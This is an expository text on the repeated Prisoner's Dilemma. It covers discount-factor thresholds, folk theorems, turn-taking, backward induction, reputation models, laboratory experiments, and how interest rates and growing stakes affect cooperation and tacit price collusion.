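With the standard payoffs, players can sustain turn-taking if their discount factor is at least 1/4. Under steady cooperation, each player could gain 2 in any round by defecting. Under turn-taking, the player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up only 1, because they get 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection, and they get 5 in the next round.

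When players take turns defecting, discounting favours whoever defects first. At δ = 0.4, that player's discounted total is 5.95 and the other's is 2.38, compared with 1.67 each under permanent defection. At δ = 0.25, the second player does no better than under permanent defection. Tossing a coin for the first turn would give each player an expected discounted average of 2.5 at any discount factor.

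Steady cooperation is sometimes easier to sustain than turn-taking. With the payoffs of 5, 4.9, 2.9 and 0 used earlier to test Rapoport's index, steady cooperation needs a δ of only about 0.05. Turn-taking can't be sustained at any δ, because its average payoff of 2.5 is less than the 2.9 from mutual defection.

Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proved that if δ is too low for either arrangement, every Nash equilibrium pays the same as permanent mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, that means any δ below 0.25. The idea of the proof is easiest to see if neither player randomises. In each round, compare two totals for the pair:

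- Their *surplus* is what they get together beyond the 2 they would get from mutual defection. It is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 0 if neither does.
- Their *temptation* is what they could gain in that round if each separately switched to defecting. It is 4 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

The surplus is never more than three times the temptation. In an equilibrium, the temptation can't exceed the present value of the later surpluses, because a player who deviates risks losing only those. If M is the largest surplus in any round, the later surpluses are worth at most Mδ/(1 − δ), so M is at most 3Mδ/(1 − δ). When δ is below 0.25, 3δ/(1 − δ) is less than 1, so M must be 0 and the players defect in every round.

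By the same accounting, if δ is between 0.25 and 0.5 and the players don't randomise, no equilibrium can include even one round of mutual cooperation. Such a round has a temptation of 4. Even if every later round had the maximum surplus of 4, those rounds would be worth only 4δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 4 when δ is below 0.5. The players can therefore do better than permanent defection only by cooperating one at a time.

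### How the range grows with patience

Stahl (1991), in *The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs*, studied how the whole set of equilibrium payoffs depends on the discount factor. The analysis uses subgame-perfect correlated equilibrium, in which players can base their moves on random signals, such as a coin toss that both can see.

Suppose both players see the result of a lottery before each round and then choose their moves without randomising privately. With the standard payoffs, the set of equilibrium payoffs, measured as discounted averages, changes at only two values of δ.

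| δ | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Only (1, 1) |
| From 0.25 to just below 0.5 | The triangle with corners (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) |
| 0.5 and above | The whole kite, including (3, 3) and (4.33, 1) |

The triangle comes from mixing mutual defection with rounds in which only one player cooperates. Once δ reaches 0.5, mutual cooperation becomes possible, and so does everything else that is feasible and individually rational. The same discount factor that allows a fair division therefore also allows Tanya to take almost all the benefit. (Private randomising can add some further payoffs when δ is just below 0.5.)

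Without a shared lottery, more patience doesn't always widen the players' options. Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000), in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, looked for the highest payoff one player can get in an efficient equilibrium, where neither player could get more without the other getting less. With their payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, only mutual defection is possible below δ = 0.5.

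At δ = 0.5, the favoured player's best plan is to exploit the other once and then cooperate forever, for a discounted average of 1.5. The other player averages 0, the same as under mutual defection. As δ rises, the first round counts for less, so the favoured player's average falls, reaching about 1.29 just below δ = 0.71. A second round of exploitation would raise it, but the other player won't accept that until δ reaches about 0.71, when the favoured player's average jumps back to 1.5.

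These jumps happen because one player can exploit the other only for a whole number of rounds. A shared lottery would remove them by letting the players add a second exploitative round with some probability. The jumps also disappear without a lottery when δ is at least 0.75, since Mailath and colleagues show that every efficient and individually rational payoff pair is then an equilibrium payoff.

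*Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames* (Berg and Kärki, 2018) calculates how patient players must be for every feasible and individually rational payoff pair to be an equilibrium payoff in symmetric games where each player has two moves. In many of these games the required discount factors are not especially high, so "patient enough" doesn't have to mean almost perfectly patient.

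### Lending to an impatient player

If Tanya has δ = 0.9 and Cinque has δ = 0.4, Cinque is too impatient for steady cooperation. But both discount factors are above 0.25, so they can take turns defecting. If Cinque defects first, his discounted average payoff is 5/1.4 = 3.57 and Tanya's is 4.5/1.9 = 2.37.

This pair lies outside the feasible figure described above. If the players were equally patient and Tanya averaged 2.37, Cinque could average at most 3.42. He can average more here because the two differ in patience. Going first instead of second raises Cinque's average by 2.14 but would raise Tanya's by only 0.26. In effect, she lends him payoff in round 1 and he repays it in round 2.

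Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved a folk theorem for two players who discount the future at different rates. Because these players can trade payoffs across time, they can usually reach more pairs of payoffs than equally patient players can. But many trades can't be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though both would end up with more than they could guarantee themselves.

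For example, Cinque might exploit Tanya in round 1 and let her exploit him in every later round. Measured from the start, he averages 3 and she averages 4.5, so both do far better than under mutual defection. But after round 1, Cinque gets zero in every round if he keeps to the arrangement and can get 1 a round by defecting, so he will defect. For such an exchange to work, the player who gains first must always have a future at least as good as permanent defection. By contrast, Lehrer and Pauzner note that when discount factors are equal, sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs.

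In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people make these trades. Their 204 participants at Princeton played a game in which each pair had to match on one of two outcomes. One paid 6 points to the first player and 1 to the second, the other paid the reverse, and players who failed to match got nothing. The experimenters gave each player a separate continuation probability, so that one player's payoffs could stop counting before the other's. Partners could chat before each repeated game but not during it.

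The table shows how often pairs took turns getting the 6 points, and how often one player got them for the first few rounds and the other got them after that. It covers the last five of the ten repeated games each participant played.

| Continuation probabilities | Took turns | Traded early payoffs for later ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% |
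| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% |

In the 90–30 pairs, the impatient player nearly always got the 6 points for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got them afterwards. If the switch comes after two rounds, the discounted averages are 5.55 for the impatient player and 5.05 for the patient one. Alternating every round, with the impatient player first, would give them only 4.85 and 3.37. Most pairs who traded switched after round 3, although switching after round 2 gives the highest combined average.

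Even the small difference between 40 and 30 percent gave the players an obvious way to decide who should go first, and they mismatched less often than the 30–30 pairs did.

People can evidently find and carry out such trades when they are allowed to talk, but repaying the loan is easier in this game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An impatient player who has already had the early 6s still gets 1 point a round by repaying and 0 by breaking the match, but Cinque, in the example above, would gain by refusing to repay. So the experiment doesn't show whether people would make or honour such loans when the borrower is tempted to default.

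### What the theorems leave open

The folk theorems describe which outcomes can occur in equilibrium but don't select one, as Roemheld stresses in discussing the kite. At δ = 0.9, payoffs of 3 each, payoffs of 4 and 1.5, and mutual defection can all occur in equilibrium, and the theorems give Tanya no reason to expect one rather than another.

Some subgame-perfect equilibria may also be less believable than they seem. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players might renegotiate after a defection if the punishment would also hurt the punisher. Suppose Tanya defects once against grim trigger. Both players then get 1 a round forever, and both would prefer to return to cooperating and get 3. If Tanya expects Cinque to agree to this, the threat won't deter her.

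One way around this is to use a punishment that benefits the punisher. Suppose that after Tanya defects, she has to cooperate for one round while Cinque defects, and then both cooperate again. If she refuses, the punishment starts over. Cinque gets 5 in the punishment round, so he has no reason to skip it. Tanya gains and loses the same amounts by defecting as she would against tit for tat, so the threshold is again 2/3, but this strategy is also subgame perfect. Tanya accepts the punishment because refusing would get her 1 now but postpone both the round at 0 and the return to cooperation.

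A forgiving punishment also helps if players sometimes misread each other's moves. The theorems above assume that everyone observes past moves accurately. If there is instead a 5 percent chance after each round of mutual cooperation that both players wrongly see a defection, cooperation under grim trigger lasts 20 rounds on average. The discounted average falls from 3 to 2.38 at δ = 0.9 and to 1.34 at δ = 0.99, because more patient players give more weight to the eventual endless punishment. With the one-round punishment, each such mistake lowers the players' combined payoff by only one point.

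Fudenberg and Maskin cite a more general warning from work by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Maskin. If players can't observe moves directly and chance affects the results, even in a two-player game, players who discount only slightly may be unable to achieve some payoffs that are possible without discounting. Theorists have since shown that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can still come close to full cooperation if their observations are accurate enough.

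The players might also be unsure of the exact discount factor, δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) deals with strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. In some games, the standard punishments require the punishers to randomise, and the later rewards that keep them willing to do so must match δ precisely. Without this precise matching, the set of equilibrium payoffs is still large but smaller than in the folk theorem. The threat of permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma involves no randomising, so it works without such matching.

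Finally, the theorems assume that complicated strategies carry no cost. As explained earlier, a cost for each internal state rules out grim trigger, and mutual cooperation then needs some opening rounds of defection and a cost of at most 1/3 per state. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* also shows that any positive cost makes the full folk theorem false. A player can gain at most 4 a round over mutual defection, so at a cost of 0.1 per state, no equilibrium strategy has more than 41 states. The finitely many strategies within that limit can produce only finitely many pairs of payoffs, while the kite contains infinitely many.

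Turn-taking is more robust than mutual cooperation here too. Each player needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and stays in the defecting state until the other player cooperates. If players care about their long-run average, this earns 2.5 minus the cost of two states. The best one-state alternative is to cooperate unconditionally, which earns 1.5 minus the cost of one state, so turn-taking is an equilibrium up to a cost of 1 per state. Above a cost of 2, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Whether there are any others between 1 and 2 is an open question, though the paper includes a conjecture that there are none.

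The gap widens under Rubinstein's stricter test, which lets players replace their strategies at any point during play. Mutual cooperation then fails at every positive cost, because once the opening defections are over, each player would gain by discarding the states that produced them. Turn-taking survives up to a cost of 1, because both players keep using both of their states throughout the game.

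## A last round that is known, and payoffs that shrink

The folk theorems assume that players are patient and never reach a round they know to be the last. Suppose instead that Tanya and Cinque both know they will play exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so there they face a single Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. In round 99, each knows that both will defect in round 100 whatever happens now. Cooperating can't earn them anything later, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this argument *backward induction*.

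Patience makes no difference to it. Let W be what the later rounds are worth to Tanya. By the time the argument reaches a given round, W is the same whichever move she makes. If Cinque cooperates, she compares 3 + δW with 5 + δW, and if he defects, she compares δW with 1 + δW. Defecting is better by 2 or by 1 at every δ. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, simply add up the payoffs, which amounts to setting δ = 1, and the argument still gives defection in every round. The payoffs can also shrink or grow over time, as long as each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma and nothing the players do changes the later payoffs. (Reinvested winnings break that last condition.)

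Always defecting is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Other Nash equilibria exist, but they differ only in what the players would do in situations that never arise. To see why, at least for players who don't randomise, suppose a pair of strategies leads to some cooperation, and Tanya cooperates in the last round in which anyone does. Both players defect from then on, so she gets 1 in each later round. If she instead defected in that round and every later one, she would gain at least 1 immediately and still get at least 1 in each later round, so the pair isn't an equilibrium.

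But defection isn't dominant in the repeated game, as Ismail (2023) points out in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*. Over 100 rounds against grim trigger, always defecting earns 104, while cooperating 99 times and then defecting earns 302. Tanya therefore has to rely on beliefs about Cinque, and she needs more of them the longer the game is. In round 100 she needs to know only her own payoffs. In round 99 she also has to know that Cinque will act rationally in round 100, and in round 98 she also has to know that he will know the same about her in round 99. By round 1 she needs 99 of these beliefs. The usual way to supply them all is to assume *common knowledge* of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

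### Ends that are only foreseeable

Few relationships have a scheduled last round. But the philosopher Gregory Kavka noticed in 1983 that the argument for defecting in every round works even if the players don't know which round will be last, as long as it is common knowledge that the game can't go beyond some particular round. If that limit is round 1,000, they would defect on reaching it, so they would also defect in round 999, and so on back to the first round. John Carroll formalized the argument in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987), and thought it cast doubt on the importance of the cooperative equilibria in endless games.

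Such bounds seem easy to find. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopkeeper can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so he and a customer can't do business more than a trillion times. If knowing this limit is enough to start the induction, they should cheat each other from the first sale.

Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that Carroll's result depends on modelling the game as finite. If the continuation probability stays constant, the number of rounds has no bound, because the chance of reaching even the trillionth round is tiny but not zero. The encyclopedia also credits them with noticing that backward induction can work without a bound. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.95 after each of the first 50 rounds and 0.15 after every later one. From round 51 on, it is below 0.2, the level under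 which defecting is the best reply to every opponent, so both players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 50, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1, even though at the start the game will probably last for many more rounds.

With these payoffs, backward induction works only if the odds drop below 0.25 and stay there, so that mutual defection is the only way to finish. If they fall only to 0.4, the players can't keep up mutual cooperation after round 50, but they can take turns exploiting each other, with a coin toss after round 50 to decide who goes first. From round 51 on, that is worth an average of 4.17 to each player, compared with 1.67 for permanent defection. If defecting in round 50 means that the turn-taking never starts, a player who defects then gains 2 but loses 0.95 × 2.5, or about 2.4. So the players can cooperate for all of the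 first 50 rounds.

Both arguments also require Smith and Jones to know or work out a great deal. Kavka's requires a particular bound that is common knowledge. If they also know the continuation probability after every sale, as the standard model assumes, they can work out exactly when the last possible sale would be, perhaps noon on a certain day in 2030. Real people may be sure that they won't trade for a thousand years and still have no idea on which day the last possible sale would fall. Becker and Cudd's version needs no bound, but Smith and Jones must be able to calculate the day on which the odds become too low, and each must expect the other to have made the same calculation.

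Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. The players can then come close to any feasible and individually rational outcome.

### Expecting defection from someone who has always cooperated

Even when the number of rounds is fixed and known, backward induction relies on an odd assumption about beliefs. Suppose Tanya and Cinque have cooperated for 98 rounds. Each must be certain that the other will defect in round 99, although neither has ever defected. Each must also still believe the other is rational after 98 moves that, according to the argument, no rational player would make.

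Some philosophers conclude that the argument defeats itself. If Tanya cooperates in round 1, Cinque has to explain her move, and he might decide that she is a player who returns cooperation. He would then do well to cooperate for a while, and she would end up with far more than 1 a round. If she can foresee this, it is rational for her to cooperate in round 1, so the same assumptions seem to imply both that she should defect and that she would do better by cooperating.

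Robert Aumann defended the argument in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. In the *centipede game*, for example, two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack, and the game ends when somebody takes two. By backward induction, the first player should take two bills immediately and leave the rest. Ken Binmore objected that if someone departed from the expected path, rational players wouldn't necessarily go on following it. The theorem doesn't cover the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players move simultaneously, but the same dispute about beliefs arises there.

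Jordan Howard Sobel, in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, traced part of the disagreement to how we read the assumptions. If players have been cooperating, it is hard to believe that they are rational. But we can restore the argument by stipulating that ideal players would still be rational in the next round even if they were to cooperate in this one. Sobel thought this had limited implications for ordinary, imperfect people. That seems right, because under the stipulation Cinque must treat every surprising move as an isolated slip, however many there have been, and he would be unwise to treat a real person that way.

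People anticipate the end of a fixed-length game, but less accurately than the theory requires. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2022), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, measured what participants expected from each other and found their beliefs mostly correct. But in games of fixed length, participants overestimated how much others would cooperate in the late rounds.

### A small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player

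Kreps and colleagues showed that a little doubt about the other player can make cooperation rational. In their main model, Tanya thinks there is a probability q that Cinque can only play tit for tat. Otherwise he is an ordinary rational player, and he knows that she is unsure which he is.

A three-round game with q = 0.7 is enough to show how this works. A rational Cinque cooperates in round 1, to hide that he is rational, and defects in rounds 2 and 3. The table gives Tanya's total payoff from four plans.

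| Tanya's moves | Cinque plays tit for tat (70%) | Cinque is rational (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, D | 11 | 4 | 8.9 |
| D, C, D | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| C, D, D | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |
| D, D, D | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Tanya should cooperate twice and then defect. If she does, a rational Cinque can get 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If he defected in round 1, Tanya would know that he was rational and would defect from then on, leaving him with 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. So both cooperate in round 1 purely out of self-interest, even though both know when the game will end.

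A 70 percent chance is hardly a small doubt, but in a longer game Cinque's reputation has more time to pay off. Measure payoffs as gains over mutual defection, so that 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 4, 2, 0 and −1, and suppose that n rounds remain:

1. If a rational Cinque defects after Tanya has cooperated, he gets at most 4 now and nothing later, because she knows what he is and ordinary backward induction takes over.
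2. If he imitates tit for tat instead, the worst he can get in this round is −1.
3. Tanya can always decide to cooperate until he defects first. With probability q he never will, so she can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 2 from the remaining rounds, even if she has just defected and has to win back his cooperation.
4. She does at least as well if he imitates tit for tat throughout, and a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 behind the opponent. So Cinque can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 7 from those rounds.

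Imitating tit for tat is therefore better if 2q(n − 2) − 8 is more than 4, or

n > 2 + 6/q.

With q = 0.1, a rational Cinque plays exactly like a tit-for-tat player until 62 rounds are left, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. Tanya may still defect occasionally in some equilibria, but the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on q and not on the length of the game. If we exclude every equilibrium for which another would leave one player better off and the other no worse off, both players cooperate in every round until at most 63 are left. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so the real endgame may be much shorter.

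Cooperation can survive until near the end even if Tanya knows that Cinque is rational, provided he isn't sure that she knows. He will imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling her, and she will pretend to be fooled because she benefits too. The same is true if he knows that she knows but she isn't sure that he does, and so on for each further level of knowledge. In general, cooperation can last this long as long as his rationality isn't common knowledge.

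It matters what kind of player Cinque might be. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting the other. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both still defect throughout. If each is unsure of the other's payoffs, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because each will cooperate only if they expect the other to. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin later showed that suitable doubts can support any level of cooperation. So the model explains cooperation only if we have some independent reason to expect tit-for-tat players. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman tries to provide such a reason, using an evolutionary model that produces the uncertainty instead of assuming it.

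Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by varying the chance that participants were playing against a computer programmed to use tit for tat. Participants cooperated more when they thought they were more likely to be playing the computer, as the theory predicts. But selfish concern about reputation could not fully explain how much they cooperated in the middle and final rounds.

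### Almost best replies and limited memories

Cooperation can also survive a known end if players don't insist on the last bit of profit. Nash made this point about the hundred-round game. With the payoffs used here, defecting in the last round gains 2, or 0.02 a round when averaged over the hundred rounds. Roy Radner, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, built a theory on this kind of near-equilibrium, in which firms accept profits close to what their best response would earn.

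The weakness is that the gain from defecting is small only when averaged over many remaining rounds. In round 100 itself, defecting pays 5 instead of 3. If players ignore gains of up to 0.1 per remaining round, they can cooperate while at least 20 rounds are left, since 2/20 = 0.1, but not until the end.

Neyman's answer, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), still assumes that players maximise exactly, but limits the number of internal states in the machines that carry out their strategies. To cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, a machine has to count the rounds, which takes 100 states. If a machine with 99 states defects against grim trigger at all, it must first do so by round 99. Defecting in round 99 gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in round 100, so it is no better than cooperating throughout. Grim trigger is therefore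 an equilibrium if neither player can use more than 99 states. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the idea to machines with far more states than the game has rounds. As the game gets longer, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the whole feasible and individually rational set, provided that the limit on at least one player's number of states doesn't grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

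All these approaches also leave equilibria with little cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a little unfortunate that they explain our ability to cooperate by limits on what we know or can do. Ismail instead judges a strategy by how much a player is sure to get if the opponent deviates profitably. Two tit-for-tat players do well by this standard over 100 rounds, because a profitable deviation still leaves the other player with nearly 300, compared with 100 under mutual defection. But this gives Tanya no reason to cooperate in round 100, where backward induction starts.

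### An experiment with shrinking rewards

People sometimes cooperate even in the last round, when a reputation is no longer useful. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) reports an experiment designed to find out why. Participants played games of exactly five rounds. In round 1 the payoffs were T = 2,600, R = 2,000, P = 1,200 and S = 200, with 300 units worth one Canadian dollar. Each later round's payoffs were δ times those of the round before. Backward induction implies defection at every δ, but if people do cooperate, their response to the rate of decline should depend on their motive.

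- A *selfish* player cares only about money and cooperates early, if at all, to encourage later cooperation.
- An *altruistic* player adds a fraction of the partner's earnings to their own.
- A *duty* player gets a fixed bonus from cooperating, whatever the partner does.
- An *efficiency-seeking* player gets a fixed bonus only when both cooperate.

The last two resemble the unconditional and conditional versions of Tanya's value for keeping faith. Under all four motives, players should cooperate more in round 1 when payoffs shrink slowly, because there is more future money to protect. The predictions differ for round 5. Selfish players should never cooperate there. The altruistic benefit of cooperating shrinks along with the money, so a faster decline shouldn't raise cooperation. But a fixed bonus grows relative to the money as the money shrinks, so duty and efficiency-seeking players should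 cooperate more in round 5 when the decline has been fast.

In the main sessions, 90 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia each played eight games at a single rate, either δ = 3/4 or δ = 1/4. They had a new partner every time, matched so that nobody could influence a future partner indirectly. Participants saw all the payoffs in advance, and Chakraborty paid them for one game chosen at random. In other sessions, another 132 people played two games at each of four rates. The table shows how many cooperated.

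| δ | Main sessions, round 1 | Main sessions, round 5 | Further sessions, round 1 | Further sessions, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 41% | 12% | 26% | 6% |
| 3/8 | – | – | 20% | 13% |
| 1/4 | 27% | 23% | 17% | 17% |

When payoffs shrank faster, players cooperated less often in round 1 and, except in the step from δ = 1 to δ = 3/4, more often in round 5. The pattern was still there after players had gained experience. In the eighth game at δ = 1/4, 10 percent cooperated in round 1 and 25 percent in round 5.

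Reputation can't explain any of the cooperation at δ = 1/4. A selfish player gives up at least 600 units by cooperating in round 1, and even the best possible future adds less than 467, so such a player should defect whatever they believe about the partner. Duty is a poor explanation too. Anyone dutiful enough to cooperate in round 1 at this δ should cooperate unconditionally in the last two rounds, when they give up almost nothing by doing so. But people who cooperated in round 1 went on to cooperate 158 times out of 193 after their partner had cooperated, and only 38 times out of 219 after their partner had defected.

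Chakraborty then estimated which mix of the four types best explained the choices in the main sessions. The ranges cover different versions of the statistical model.

| Type | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Selfish | 40–49% |
| Efficiency-seeking | 36–45% |
| Altruistic | 6–20% |
| Duty | 1–4% |

The estimated bonus for efficiency-seeking players was about 300 units, or one dollar, each time both cooperated. With that bonus, a player in round 5 should cooperate at δ = 3/4 only if they think their partner is at least 74 percent likely to cooperate. At δ = 1/4, just over 1 percent is enough. For these players, the last round is then a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. This weakens backward induction, because players can withhold cooperation in the last round from a partner who defects earlier.

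At δ = 1/4, the money at stake in round 5 was tiny: defecting against a cooperator gained less than one cent, compared with about 63 cents at δ = 3/4. Players still responded strongly to what their partners did, whereas inattentive players would have chosen more or less at random. When both players had cooperated in round 4 at δ = 1/4, they cooperated 93 percent of the time in round 5. This is good evidence that many people value mutual cooperation for itself, though not that they would give up much money for it.

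The estimated shares are less certain than the pattern in the table. They assume that the bonus stays the same size as the stakes shrink, and without that assumption efficiency-seeking wouldn't predict the rise in round 5. They also assume that players expect any defection to end cooperation for good, and they leave out limited foresight and mistakes in reasoning. The estimates also require rather extreme beliefs. After mutual defection in round 4 at δ = 1/4, an efficiency-seeking player should defect again only if nearly 99 percent sure that the partner will. Because participants received all their money after the session, the experiment measures their response to shrinking stakes, not how much they discount the future.

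## Payoffs invested outside the game, and stakes that grow on their own

In Chakraborty's experiment, the payoffs shrank from round to round, but money can also grow between rounds. If Tanya invests her winnings outside the game, early dollars earn interest for longer than late ones, which gives her more reason to defect. She has more reason to cooperate if the stakes of the game itself grow, because later rounds then matter more.

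Take a game with no known last round, and suppose that Tanya puts each payoff into an account that pays interest at a rate r per round. After n rounds, she has

x₁(1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹ + x₂(1 + r)ⁿ⁻² + … + xₙ.

Dividing by (1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹ doesn't change which plan leaves her with more money, and it gives

x₁ + x₂/(1 + r) + x₃/(1 + r)² + …

This is the present-value formula with δ = 1/(1 + r), so investing works like discounting, even if Tanya isn't impatient. A higher interest rate makes cooperation less attractive, even though it makes saving more rewarding, because she gets the proceeds of defecting earlier and can invest them for longer.

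If we put 1/(1 + r) in place of δ in the grim-trigger threshold, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), we get 1 + r ≤ (T − P)/(T − R), and therefore

r ≤ (R − P)/(T − R).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 2/2, or 100 percent per round. Tanya does better by defecting only if the 2 she gains now earns more interest each round than the 2 she loses in every later round.

Tit for tat has a stricter limit of 50 percent growth per round. A single defection against it gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so defecting is worthwhile if the 2 grows to more than 3 in one round. In general, the limit is (2R − T − S)/(T − R).

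The table shows two accounts at 20 percent interest, one for a player who always cooperates and one for a player who always defects. Both players face grim trigger.

| After round | Cooperator's account | Defector's account | Defector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6.60 | 7.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10.92 | 9.40 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 16.10 | 12.28 | −3.82 |
| 5 | 22.32 | 15.74 | −6.59 |

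Each round, the defector's lead earns interest and then falls by 2, because the cooperator gets 3 and the defector gets 1. The cooperator is ahead from round 3 at 20 percent interest, from round 5 at 90 percent, and from round 8 at 99 percent.

At 100 percent, the interest on the defector's $2 lead exactly replaces the $2 that the defector loses each round. The balances after each of the first four rounds are $3, $9, $21 and $45 for the cooperator and $5, $11, $23 and $47 for the defector, who stays $2 ahead forever. The two plans are still equally good at this threshold, because the present value of the $2 lead shrinks towards zero (it is less than a cent by round 9). Above 100 percent, the lead grows. At 150 percent, it is $2, $3, $5.50 and then $11.75.

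These are rates per round, so the time between rounds matters. At 5 percent a year, money takes about 14 years to double, so interest alone would justify defecting against grim trigger only if the rounds were more than 14 years apart. The limit depends on the payoffs, though, and falls to about 1 percent per round if R is 1.04 instead of 3.

### When the market rate replaces a player's own patience

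Suppose Tanya's own discount factor is 0.4, too low for her to cooperate with a grim-trigger player, but she can borrow and save as much as she likes at 20 percent. At that rate, cooperating forever is worth $18 now and defecting is worth $10. Even if she wants the money immediately, she should cooperate and borrow against her future earnings to spend the $18 today. Her impatience affects only when she spends the money.

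The same reasoning can make a very patient player defect. At an interest rate of 150 percent per round, defecting is worth $5.67 today and cooperating is worth $5. By defecting and saving, the player can spend $3.40 in every round, compared with $3 from cooperating.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) accordingly sets a firm's discount factor at 1/(1 + r) if the firm faces no risk and has free access to credit. Players with different discount factors might lend each other payoffs within the game, but Tanya and Cinque have no reason to do so if both have such access, because each can use a bank instead.

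The market rate doesn't replace a player's patience if the payoffs are years in prison, because nobody can deposit those. It may not replace it for money either, because a bank might refuse to lend against Tanya's future earnings, which depend on Cinque's cooperation. If she can't borrow and needs the money now, her own discount factor of 0.4 applies and she should defect. If she can borrow only at 120 percent, defecting is still worth more to her, $5.83 compared with $5.50 for cooperating. A player with the same payoffs and plenty of savings earning 5 percent should cooperate.

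Firms have similar problems. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) note that a firm may have to pay a premium for its own risk even when financial markets are efficient. In an earlier study of international cartels, they found that market interest rates had little effect on whether a cartel broke up, but that the financial weakness of its members was important. In *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2007) notes that a firm's discount factor may also depend on the chance that its product will become obsolete and on how long its rivals take to detect cheating.

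### Stakes that grow whatever the players do

Now suppose that all four payoffs grow by a factor of 1 + g from each round to the next, and that nothing the players do affects this growth. If the game continues after each round with probability p, a payoff due next round is 1 + g times as large as the same payoff now, arrives with probability p, and loses a round's interest. Its weight is therefore

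p(1 + g)/(1 + r).

This effective discount factor replaces δ. The gain from defecting and the losses that follow both grow over time, so Tanya faces the same comparison in every round. The thresholds are still 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit for tat. The table shows the effect of growth at an interest rate of 150 percent.

| p | g | Effective factor | Cooperate with grim trigger? | Keep cooperating with tit for tat? |
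|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.40 | No | No |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 75% | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.56 | Yes | No |

If inflation raises both prices and stakes by 5 percent a round and the bank pays 8 percent, the discount factor is 1.05/1.08, or about 0.97. It depends only on the real interest rate, which here is just under 3 percent.

The sums are finite only if the effective factor is below 1. With no risk of the game ending, growth of 30 percent and interest of 20 percent give a factor of 1.08. Each round then adds more to the total than the last, so cooperating and defecting both have an infinite present value. The cooperator still moves ahead in round 2 and gains more in every later round, but we can see this only by comparing running totals.

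### Price collusion in growing and fluctuating markets

Economists have worked out many of the consequences in models of price collusion. Suppose two firms make the same product at the same cost. If both charge the monopoly price, they share a profit of 100, so R = 50. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole market, so T = 100. After that, a price war pushes prices down to cost and profits to zero, so P = 0. The threshold discount factor is again 1/2, and the interest-rate limit is 100 percent. With n firms, as Ivaldi and colleagues show, the limit is 1/(n − 1), so it is 50 percent for three firms and 25 percent for five. (Cooperation between the firms is bad for their customers, and antitrust law usually bans explicit agreements. The firms therefore have to rely on threats.)

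Customers can make these threats less effective. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion among suppliers. Large, infrequent orders raise the gain from undercutting a rival and delay the retaliation. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 per month can easily collude if they compete every month, but if they compete once a year, the factor between contests is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, which is too low to sustain collusion.

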